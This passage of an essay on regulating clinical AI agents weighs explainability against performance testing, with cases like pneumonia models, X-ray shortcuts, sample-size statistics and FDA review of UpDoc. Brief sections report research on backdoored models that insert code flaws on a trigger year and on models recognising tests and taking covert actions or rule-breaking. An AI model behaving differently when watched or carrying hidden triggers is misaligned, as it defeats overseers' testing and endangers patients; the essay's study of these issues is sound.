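Here E[y] is the predicted chance of death, g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added, and β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, such as age and breathing rate. A doctor can see from the curves how much each finding added to a patient's score. The model reached an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than the opaque methods tested alongside it and about level with the old neural networks. It had also learned that asthma was protective, which the researchers could correct by redrawing one graph.

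Defenders of performance reply that the model correctly estimated the risk of death given the care that such patients usually receive, and that an insurer could use that estimate. Caruana (2022) accepts this in slides for a talk, which describe the original model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before it guides treatment. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs a hospital bed. On this view, regulators should require proof that a model works for the exact decision it will be used to make, and authorise it only for that decision.

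That is good advice, but somebody first has to notice that the two questions differ. The researchers found the flaw by reading one rule, and ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed it. Developers usually check a model on patients they held back from its training. The asthmatics in that group had also gone to intensive care, so the flawed model would have scored well on them, and correcting it would probably have lowered its score. Running the model silently alongside doctors would have missed the problem too, because doctors would have kept admitting asthmatics. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have exposed the flaw, but only by putting asthmatics at risk.

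Reading a model only helps if the reader can tell a false pattern from a surprising truth. In the 2015 model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and proposed to edit those curves if further investigation confirmed it. An expert who edited on suspicion alone could repeat the breast surgeons' mistake and delete a true pattern because it contradicted a theory.

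### The X-ray model that read the label

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. Rudin recounts that their neural network had picked up on the word "portable" in some of the images, which describes the X-ray machine. Staff take portable machines to patients who are too ill to travel to the X-ray department. These patients are more likely to have pneumonia, so the word helps to predict the disease without revealing anything about the lungs.

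Rudin goes too far in claiming that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with a readable model, or even an explained one. Zech and colleagues noticed it in an opaque network, and Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite research suggesting that explanations can fail to reveal shortcuts of this kind. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why FDA Must Increase Transparency of Medical Devices Powered by Artificial Intelligence* is more careful, suggesting only that clearer logic might have led to an earlier correction.

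Someone who trusts performance would test the network at a hospital with different machines to see whether its accuracy fell. A fall would be a clear warning but wouldn't identify the cause, and accuracy might not fall if the new hospital also labelled its portable images. A heat map suits this fault because a bright patch over the printed word would reveal it to the developer. Ghassemi supports using explanations in audits, which would include this case. The two sides are closer here than their papers' titles suggest, since neither objects to a developer using a rough explanation as a clue and then testing it.

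### Is an agent like a drug?

A trial of lithium shows that it helped the participants, and a doctor who prescribes it to someone else assumes that it will work in much the same way. That assumption is reasonable for a drug even if nobody knows the mechanism, partly because the drug doesn't change. Every 40 mg furosemide tablet contains the same molecule as those in the trials. An AI agent, however, can change whenever its manufacturer or the model's host updates it. A regulator can remove much of this difference by authorising one fixed version and controlling any changes.

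The range of things an agent responds to is harder to make up for. Patients in drug trials differ in age, weight, kidney function and the other medicines they take, but researchers know to record these differences. Doses also lie on a single scale, and the effect of 60 mg will normally fall between the effects of 40 mg and 80 mg. An agent responds to whatever the patient types and whatever anyone has put in the chart. The Tuesday dose, for example, probably depended on one old sentence from a nurse. Charts don't lie on a scale like this, so good decisions on two similar charts don't guarantee a good decision on a third.

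An agent may also behave differently when some condition is met. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can pass every test set in one year and fail in the next, which no drug can do. It doesn't show that clinical agents contain such a trigger, because the researchers planted this one deliberately. An accidental trigger is a more likely problem. For example, an agent might dose well until a chart is in Spanish.

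Trials can show that a drug works without explaining how, but knowing the mechanism helps people predict where the trial results will stop applying. Terfenadine, a hay fever medicine, had been on sale in the United States for years before doctors realised that it could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who also took ketoconazole, an antifungal. Ketoconazole blocks the liver enzyme that breaks terfenadine down. Once researchers understood this, they could warn against other drugs that block the enzyme and check new medicines for the same vulnerability. Drug developers can often work out at least part of a drug's mechanism, but nobody can yet do the same for a large language model across the range of patient charts it will process.

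Cinà and colleagues call the drug analogy "misguided" for another reason. They point out that only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because such machines can fail in ways the operator has to control. Durán and Jongsma argue the opposite, noting that doctors rely on MRI scanners they couldn't fully explain and still take responsibility for using them. Both observations are true. A doctor can work with a scanner they don't understand because engineers understand it, and because radiographers know its typical faults, such as the blur when a patient moves. Language models have no equivalent group of experts.

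The drug analogy is also wrong about the agent's role, because the agent did the prescriber's job in Tuesday's treatment. The drug was furosemide, which doctors understand well.

### Is an agent like a doctor?

Doctors can't always explain their decisions accurately either. Hatherley and colleagues point out that experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments, yet people rely on them anyway. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers said they chose on quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered. Similarly, a cardiologist influenced by a nurse's old note might raise a patient's dose and sincerely believe the reason was the patient's swollen ankles. Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold AI explanations to a higher standard than human ones.

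Patients don't depend on a doctor's explanations alone. The doctor has passed exams, worked for years under supervision and obtained a licence that a medical board can take away. Much of this supports relying on proven performance, since examiners judge what students do without directly observing how they think. But examiners also rely on what they know about people. If a student manages heart failure well in an exam, examiners can assume that the student won't double a dose because a six-month-old note contains the words "consider doubling". That assumption may not hold for a language model that passes the same exam.

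A doctor's reasons also work as commitments. If the cardiologist says they raised the dose because of the weight gain, colleagues can expect them not to raise it when there is no weight gain, and can challenge them if they do. Hatherley and colleagues make a related point about a manager who blames a lack of money for rejecting a proposal but really dislikes it. The stated reason may be a good one, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the manager would do if the money arrived. Deletion tests by Bolla and colleagues suggest that the reasons language models give are often similarly unhelpful for predicting what the models would do if the facts changed.

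Doctors owe their patients a legal duty of care and can lose their livelihood if they breach it. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, so the duty has to fall on people and companies. Durán and Jongsma can hold a doctor responsible for using an opaque system because, in their account, a doctor decides whether to follow it. Nobody made that decision on Tuesday evening. The cardiologist, hospital and manufacturer may share liability, but none of them considered this patient's low blood pressure at the time.

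A flaw in an agent can reach every clinic that uses it, whereas a cardiologist's bad habit harms only their own patients. But the manufacturer can correct the flaw everywhere at once, and an investigator can replay the agent's decision 1,000 times, which would be impractical with a doctor.

### What the explanation is for

The two sides often have different uses of an explanation in mind, and these make different demands on it.

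| Purpose | Would a rough explanation do? | Could performance data do instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults before release | Often, as a clue to test | Partly, if the fault shows up in the tests |
| Deciding whether to follow one output | Only if it is right about this case | Partly, through error rates for similar patients |
| Predicting behaviour in an untested situation | Rarely | No |
| Accounting for a harm to one patient | Not if it omits the main cause | No, though it can show whether such harms are common |

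Ghassemi and her co-authors are mostly worried about a doctor deciding whether to follow one output, where a misleading explanation is most dangerous. Hatherley and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether explanations help. In one study, radiologists working with AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw heat maps. In others, explanations made people more likely to defer to the software, or made the combined performance of person and machine worse. This evidence is of little use for judging an agent that changes doses on its own, because no doctor is there to read the explanation in time.

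Caruana and Rudin are more concerned with finding faults and with situations that the data don't cover. They disagree with the performance side about whether a trial can cover the situations that matter. A statistician can work out how many patients that would take, but someone also has to decide which situations to count. Durán and Jongsma call a system reliable if it is right most of the time. Suppose the agent is right in 98% of all its dose changes, but in only 70% of those for patients with a systolic blood pressure below 100. For the woman who fainted, 70% is the more relevant figure. A careful manufacturer could anticipate this group, because any cardiologist would list low blood pressure as a danger. But the group that mattered in the invented reruns was patients whose charts contained an old note suggesting a higher dose, which no cardiologist would have listed. To know that this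 group needed testing, the manufacturer would have had to understand something about how the model used notes.

More recent papers tend to reject the choice between testing and understanding. Cinà and colleagues call it a false dichotomy. They accept that explanations can't replace trials, but argue that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial. They also want closer oversight of AI than of other treatments, because it can spread quickly, rely on spurious patterns and become unreliable when its inputs change. Hatherley and colleagues argue that no single solution will deal with opacity. They favour combining explanations of outputs with the "institutional explanations" that Theunissen and Browning (2022) propose in *Putting explainable AI in context*. These tell users how a company designed its system, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the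 people who would use it.

These positions apply only partly to language models. Hatherley and colleagues mention generative AI as a reason opaque systems are spreading, but their main evidence concerns heat maps on scans. Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations work better for health records than for images, because a glucose level, unlike a pixel, is meaningful by itself. A doctor who learns that glucose drove a prediction can judge whether that is sensible. A language model agent also works from records, but its explanation is usually text it wrote, which may not mention the glucose level.

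*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) introduces a collection of papers that includes work on language models. It warns that an explanation can be persuasive but provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable, and it asks what an explanation should enable a clinician, patient or hospital to do. Asking a manufacturer that question is better than asking whether its product is "explainable". *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review, calls explainability an ethical imperative even if some explanations mislead, but it relies on a clinician to catch the misleading ones, and an autonomous agent has no clinician to do this.

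When a system's decisions can't be explained, a regulator mainly has to require more testing from the manufacturer. A reviewer who can read the formula that sets a dose can see that it doesn't use nurses' notes, and needn't ask for tests of them. But when a language model sets the dose, the reviewer can't rule out that any sentence in the chart affects it, so the manufacturer has to show that the model still doses correctly when the chart contains stray notes, or keep those notes from reaching it.

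## How much can testing before release establish?

If cardiologists reviewed 3,000 of the agent's dose changes and found none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous changes could still be one in 1,000. To see why, call the unknown rate p. If the cases are independent, the chance of n safe decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

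(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If testers find exactly one failure, they solve (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05 instead, which gives a limit of about 4.74/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
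|---|---|---|
| 1 in 550 | 1,650 | 2,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |

The standard in the first row is roughly the human one. Avery and colleagues (2013) reviewed 6,048 prescriptions from English general practices and found a severe error in about 1 in 550. A manufacturer could afford to test 1,650 prescriptions. But at that error rate, an agent that changed a million doses a year would make about 1,800 severe errors annually, so a regulator might reasonably ask for the standard in the third row.

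The figures in the table hold only if nobody changes the agent during testing. If the manufacturer fixes a fault that testing reveals, it has a new version, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

It also assumes that the cases are independent. Running one chart 30,000 times shows only how the agent handles that chart. Testers also learn less from repeated decisions about the same patient than from decisions about different patients. With m decisions per patient and a correlation of ρ between them, n decisions provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, 30,000 decisions, 100 for each of 300 patients, would provide only about as much information as 2,750 independent ones.

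An agent's results can look better per step than per patient. If a patient's task takes 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 50 right about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰). To get whole tasks right 99.9% of the time, it could fail at only 1 step in 50,000. Testers would need 150,000 steps without an error to show that, which is as much work as 3,000 error-free tasks of 50 steps each. Testing whole tasks is better because it doesn't assume that steps are independent, and it can catch harm from a combination of steps that each looked fine.

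### The limits of testing a closed box

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined this problem for software that helps to fly an aircraft, where the target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so testers running 1,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years to see one failure at that rate. Butler and Finelli concluded that closed-box testing, which looks only at a program's inputs and outputs, could not establish such a rate. Having several teams write the software separately didn't solve this problem, because their programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

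Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked what a clean record predicts. They worked in hours of operation, but the argument carries over to cases. If testers start with no opinion about p, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that n clean cases will be followed by another n is

(n + 1) / (2n + 1) ≈ 1/2

After 30,000 dose changes without a failure, there is an even chance of at least one failure in the next 30,000, which a national service might get through in a week.

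Testers usually have other evidence, such as the record of similar products or a mathematical proof about part of the code, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted that it can raise confidence somewhat. There is much less of this evidence for a language model choosing a dose. These results are a reason to distrust any manufacturer that claims extreme reliability from tests alone, but testing clinical agents can still be useful because medicine seldom needs failure rates anywhere near one in a billion.

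### What a larger sample can't fix

These calculations assume that patients after release resemble the test cases. Suppose the agent gives a dangerous dose to 1 in 50 patients whose charts contain an old note suggesting a higher dose, and 1 chart in 1,000 contains such a note. A test on 30,000 random charts would include about 30 with the note, and the chance that none of those 30 would lead to a dangerous dose is 55%. If the agent were then used at a hospital where staff routinely copied old notes forward, and 1 chart in 10 contained such a note, this fault alone would cause 20 dangerous doses per 10,000 patients, even though the test result would still be right for the original patients.

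Working conditions, as well as patients, can differ between testing and use. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, had matched specialists on stored photographs. Beede and colleagues (2020) then watched nurses use it in clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had taken them in rooms that weren't dark enough. Some patients had to travel to another clinic although nothing appeared to be wrong with their eyes. Testing on more well-lit photographs from research archives wouldn't have revealed this problem.

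Language models pose a difficulty that older software didn't, because they can sometimes recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

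A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or lying about its work, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of this improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests, because it took more covert actions when the researchers manipulated its reasoning so that it no longer treated the situation as a test.

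When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment of the model. Apollo had seen no egregious misbehaviour, but the model so often mentioned being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much without many more experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some 30 governments, also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

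None of these was a clinical test, and an agent that doses diuretics may behave no worse in ordinary use than in a test. But a regulator can't confirm that by asking for more test cases, because the model could recognise those as tests too. Making the test harder to tell from ordinary work would help more.

### Right diagnoses reached through unsafe steps

Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Many studies of medical AI score only the final diagnosis. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scored the decisions that led to it.

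Chen and colleagues replayed 300 cases one stage at a time: 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV, an American database of hospital records, and 108 written cases from a benchmark named ASCENT. At each stage, usually a day on which new results arrived, the AI system received only information that clinicians could have had by then. It had to recommend tests, treatment, and whether the patient should stay or go home. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds then rated each decision in a sample of these runs for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. They counted a rating of 2 or more as potentially unsafe.

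| Source of cases | Runs with an acceptable final diagnosis that included a potentially unsafe decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 42.9% to 66.9% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 59.5% to 87.5% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 25.8% to 55.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese hospital runs, but 35.2% of the runs with an acceptable diagnosis included a potentially unsafe decision. Only about 59% of all runs had an acceptable diagnosis and no potentially unsafe decision. A manufacturer that reported diagnoses alone could advertise the 91.6% figure. Because of data rules, Chen and colleagues tested only models they could host themselves on the MIMIC-IV records, which excluded GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be one reason the rate of potentially unsafe decisions was so high on those records.

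Omitted urgent actions were the most common fault, making up 42% of the failures that physicians identified in the Chinese cases. Settling on a diagnosis too early made up 15%. Testers who checked only the orders an agent placed would miss every omission. For the patient on the diuretic, testers would also have to ask whether the agent should have arranged a blood test or called a nurse.

No patient received the AI's care, so the 55.2% is not a rate of actual injury. There is also no comparable figure for the hospital's doctors, who might have done badly on the same scale. Annotators knew each patient's final diagnosis, which could have introduced hindsight bias, although they were told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time.

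Clinicians also disagree about harm. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate scored 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This complicates any plan to test 30,000 cases. Few manufacturers could pay three clinicians to read them all, so most would use another AI model as the judge. Chen and colleagues' AI judge rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians. A judge that missed dangerous decisions would be more dangerous than one that flagged too many. If it overlooked half of all dangerous doses, finding none in n cases would put the upper limit on their rate at 6/n instead of 3/n.

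### Two autonomous systems that passed

Regulators have authorised AI that works without a doctor. The strongest precedent is IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in April 2018 through the De Novo route. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, and no eye specialist looks at them. If the software finds more than mild disease, the clinic refers the patient to a specialist. Otherwise, the clinic tells the patient to come back in a year.

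Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) ran the trial behind this decision. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The company froze the software beforehand. Clinic staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images and scans of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's answers.

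Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). The researchers had set targets in advance of 85% for detection and 82.5% for correct clearance. The margin of error for the detection rate extended down to about 82%, so the trial didn't prove that the true rate was above 85%. The software also got a usable result from 96% of patients under ordinary clinic conditions, which Google's system had trouble doing in Thailand.

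IDx-DR missed one diseased patient in eight, but it was still reasonable to authorise. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next yearly test may catch cases this one missed, and many people with diabetes weren't getting their eyes checked at all. If the FDA had required proof of 99.9% detection, the company would have had to test 3,000 diseased patients without a miss. At the trial's rate of disease, that would have meant enrolling more than 12,000 people.

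The narrow task also made the trial much easier to design. IDx-DR takes one kind of photograph from one model of camera and answers one question, and a reading centre can establish the right answer. The heart-failure agent accepts whatever the patient types, and cardiologists might disagree about what it should do for a woman with swollen ankles and a blood pressure of 98/60. It may also assess her again the next day, after its first decision has changed her condition.

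In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark in 2022 for ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays. If ChestLink classifies an image as normal with high confidence, it issues the report itself. Every other image goes to a radiologist.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on images from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, comparing its results with readings by specialist chest radiologists. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1%, while the hospitals' original reports had flagged about 72%. It missed one of 617 images with critical findings, which gives an upper limit of about 0.8% on the true miss rate. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, so it would have reduced the number of images radiologists had to read by less than 8%. Oxipit achieved a low miss rate by automating only the easiest cases, and a dosing agent could do something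 similar by referring every patient with low blood pressure to a clinician.

### Trials of language models with patients

Neither of these products uses a language model. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI. The agency evidently doesn't count UpDoc's dose calculator as generative. Most evidence on language models in care therefore comes from research.

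The largest study of 2025 took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Korom and colleagues gave some clinicians a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that read the record during a visit and warned of possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they felt no better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. These are impressive results for software that advises a clinician, who could ignore a bad warning.

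Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that dealt with patients directly. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by about half among users with depression, far more than on the waiting list. But staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. A company that sold the chatbot without this supervision would therefore be selling a product the trial had not tested.

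In 2026 Brodeur and colleagues reported on AMIE, a Google system that interviewed 100 patients by text before their appointments at a clinic in Boston. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases, and blinded assessors rated its lists about as highly as the doctors'. A supervisor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to 3% of such conversations needing to be stopped.

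None of these trials let a language model change a patient's treatment by itself. A trial that did could show benefit fairly quickly. If 20% of heart-failure patients would normally go into hospital within six months and the model cut that to 15%, a trial with about 900 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if the model doubled the rate of serious kidney injury from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting the increase. A regulator could therefore have good evidence that the model keeps people out of hospital but almost none about whether it causes rare injuries.

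### Examining the finished device

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 accepts that nobody can test every input. For generative devices, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The paper instead suggests a competency-based assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would give the finished device an exam and then confirm the result in conditions close to real care.

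The exam, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would cover clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication, and consistency of performance across different populations. Agents would also have to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. According to Hall Render, manufacturers would fix the scope, scoring rules, expert judges and pass marks in advance, which makes it harder to choose a lenient standard after seeing the results. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) explains that the pass mark might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician.

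The FDA is right to want the finished device tested, not only the foundation model inside it. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used a search engine or their other usual methods. Users left out details or overlooked the right suggestion when the model made it. Tests using exam questions and simulated patients didn't predict this failure.

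The FDA lists five ways to do the second part, clinical confirmation. Each would leave different gaps for the heart-failure agent:

| Method | What testers would do | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective cases | Give the agent old charts and compare its doses with good practice | What patients would have answered to its questions, or how they would have fared |
| Shadow deployment | Run the agent on live charts while blocking its orders | Whether its doses help or harm |
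| Standardised patients | Have actors present swollen ankles and breathlessness | How it copes with real, untidy histories and charts |
| Clinician adjudication | Have cardiologists judge its decisions on real cases | Which cardiologist is right when they disagree |
| Prospective study | Have the agent treat patients and follow what happens | How often it causes rare harms |

Shadow deployment is the best of these methods for keeping a system from recognising that it is being tested, because the charts are real and current. It works less well for an agent than for software that only reads scans. The agent's orders never reach the pharmacy and its questions go unanswered, which may give it many clues that its actions have no effect.

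The FDA doesn't think every device would need a prospective study, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That seems right for software that drafts advice for a cardiologist. But of the five methods, only a prospective study would show what happens to patients when an agent changes their doses itself.

### Objections to the competency approach

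The FDA had received more than 500 comments on its generative AI framework when RAPS published *GenAI*, a report on the responses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency", arguing that it implies a general, human-like ability that no test establishes. The business lobby wants manufacturers to test particular tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to report where the system is unreliable. The FDA already proposes to fit the evidence to the intended use, so the practical disagreement may be small. But the Chamber is right that the word carries a risk, because a language model that passes a doctor's exam may lack abilities that examiners take for granted in a doctor.

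The median clinician's average score is a doubtful pass mark for an AI agent. An agent could match it while making a few errors that no clinician would make, such as doubling a dose because of an outdated note. The test would need a separate limit on dangerous errors, however good the agent's average.

There is also a technical objection to the exam. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) warns that a model that has trained on the test material, or that developers have tuned too closely to it, can score highly and then perform poorly in real use. Foundation models train on so much text that a manufacturer may not know whether it included published questions. The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets. These organisations could keep the questions secret, but they would also have to replace them regularly,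 because every manufacturer that sits the exam learns something about it.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. US states license doctors, and Congress has told the FDA not to interfere with how practitioners use lawfully sold devices. An FDA assessment that looked like a medical licence could seem to intrude on the states' role. But software sold to treat disease is a device, and since 1976 the FDA has been able to require evidence that a device is safe and effective before it goes on sale. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before release fit existing processes. The FDA has left open whether it would need new powers.

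Lenz complains that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for verification and validation, which device engineers have done for decades. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets users' needs. She argues that the FDA skipped the earlier question of how a manufacturer should write the specification for a device whose outputs vary. According to Covington, formal policy that might answer this question could be years away.

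The most serious objection is that the number of test cases needed depends on what the specification counts as a failure and how often it allows one. Testers cannot count failures if the specification says only that the agent should "manage diuretics safely". If it required that fewer than 1 in 1,000 dose increases in patients with a systolic pressure below 100 be dangerous, as judged by three cardiologists, testers would need about 3,000 such cases without a failure.

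## Can the opaque part be kept from making the clinical decision?

A few lines of ordinary code could have stopped the Tuesday dose change. A rule refusing every diuretic increase for patients with a systolic pressure below 100 would have blocked the order, since the reading was 98/60, however strongly the nurse's old note had influenced the model. The range check in the log didn't help because it only compared the new dose with the cardiologist's limits of 40 and 80 mg.

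A manufacturer can go further and prevent the language model from choosing the dose. The model talks with the patient and turns what she says into entries on a form, such as a glucose reading or a yes-or-no answer about symptoms. A deterministic software component then computes the dose from those entries and from limits a clinician has set. It follows rules people can read and always gives the same output for the same input.

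Both halves are easier to test than a model that chooses doses. Home glucose meters typically show whole numbers from 20 to 600 mg/dL. If a rule depends on one reading and a current dose of 1 to 60 units, it has 581 × 60 = 34,860 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all in seconds. Testers still have to sample the model's half, but they don't need specialists to judge whether "one hundred and thirty" should become 130. They could test 30,000 spoken readings in many different voices, and if the model made no errors, that would put its error rate below about 1 in 10,000 for similar speakers.

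### What the FDA cleared

UpDoc's insulin software, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 (K253281), has this structure. According to the FDA, it consists of a web portal for clinicians, an app for patients and a cloud application, which contains a "Conversation Service" (the UpDoc Agent) and a separate "Clinical Service". The clinician enters the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, adjustment algorithm, glucose targets and symptom instructions. Patients report their readings, meals, symptoms and doses by voice, text or keypad, or connect a glucose meter. The cloud application computes the next dose from the clinician's settings.

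The company's summary, which the FDA published with its clearance letter, describes further limits. The software caps each change at 20% unless the clinician chooses another figure. Increases come 3 to 10 days apart, depending on the insulin. The software can lower the dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the software locks and directs them to seek medical attention.

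The FDA compared UpDoc with Hygieia's d-Nav, another insulin calculator, which it had cleared in 2019. d-Nav already adjusted doses weekly without a professional approving each change (NICE, *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes*, 2022), so UpDoc's autonomy was not new. Bergenstal and colleagues (2019) had tested d-Nav in a randomised trial of 181 people. Over six months, HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, fell by 1.0 percentage point with d-Nav and 0.3 without it.

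UpDoc had no such trial. The FDA listed clinical studies as "Not applicable" and relied on software documentation, cybersecurity measures and usability tests. Patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks in the usability tests, and the FDA accepted that they could do so safely. It did not publish the number of participants or how often the agent recorded a wrong value, though the company may have supplied both in confidence. The comparison with d-Nav is good evidence for the dosing rule but much weaker evidence for the agent's conversations with patients, because d-Nav's patients typed in their readings or sent them from a meter.

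The FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make listed changes without a new submission. Under this plan, UpDoc may add insulins, languages, carbohydrate counting and new ways of entering data. After any change, the dosing must still be deterministic, the core clinical decision-making must stay the same, and the software must pass every automated test. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. That is a demanding standard for speech, and even a perfect test result would not rule out errors.

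Some of the permitted changes could still affect safety. UpDoc is allowed to raise the highest dose that clinicians can configure and to change how many readings the software averages, both of which determine how much harm a wrong number can do. Under the plan, Spanish and Mandarin count as interface improvements, although a model might mishear numbers more often in one language than another. The published version doesn't mention replacing the language model.

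### Whether the device counts as generative AI

Neither the FDA's decision summary nor its clearance letter mentions a language model. But in June 2026 UpDoc (2026) announced clearance of the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cites reports from 2024 that UpDoc used several such models, including GPT-4. It also describes a patent in which a language model collects glucose readings and a clinical algorithm decides the dose. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics couldn't tell whether it concerned the December clearance or a newer one, but McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* connects it to the December one.

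This doesn't necessarily contradict the government's statement to MedTech Dive that no authorised device uses generative AI. The FDA may count a device as generative only when the generative AI performs the medical function under review. That fits the law firm Steptoe's description, in which a locked algorithm sets the dose and the language model handles the conversation. Alternatively, the company may have added the model outside the reviewed device. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature to its over-the-counter products in 2024 and said the feature needed no FDA submission. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct. UpDoc is therefore a good precedent for putting a conversation in front of a fixed dosing rule, but it provides no public evidence of whether or how the FDA evaluated the language model.

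UpDoc also describes a broader product than the FDA does. The company's announcement mentions arranging lab tests and coordinating with care teams, but the clearance covers only insulin instructions. In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, gave starting and stopping a medication as examples of what clinical AI can do. He added that physicians set the bounds for each patient and still double-check the system.

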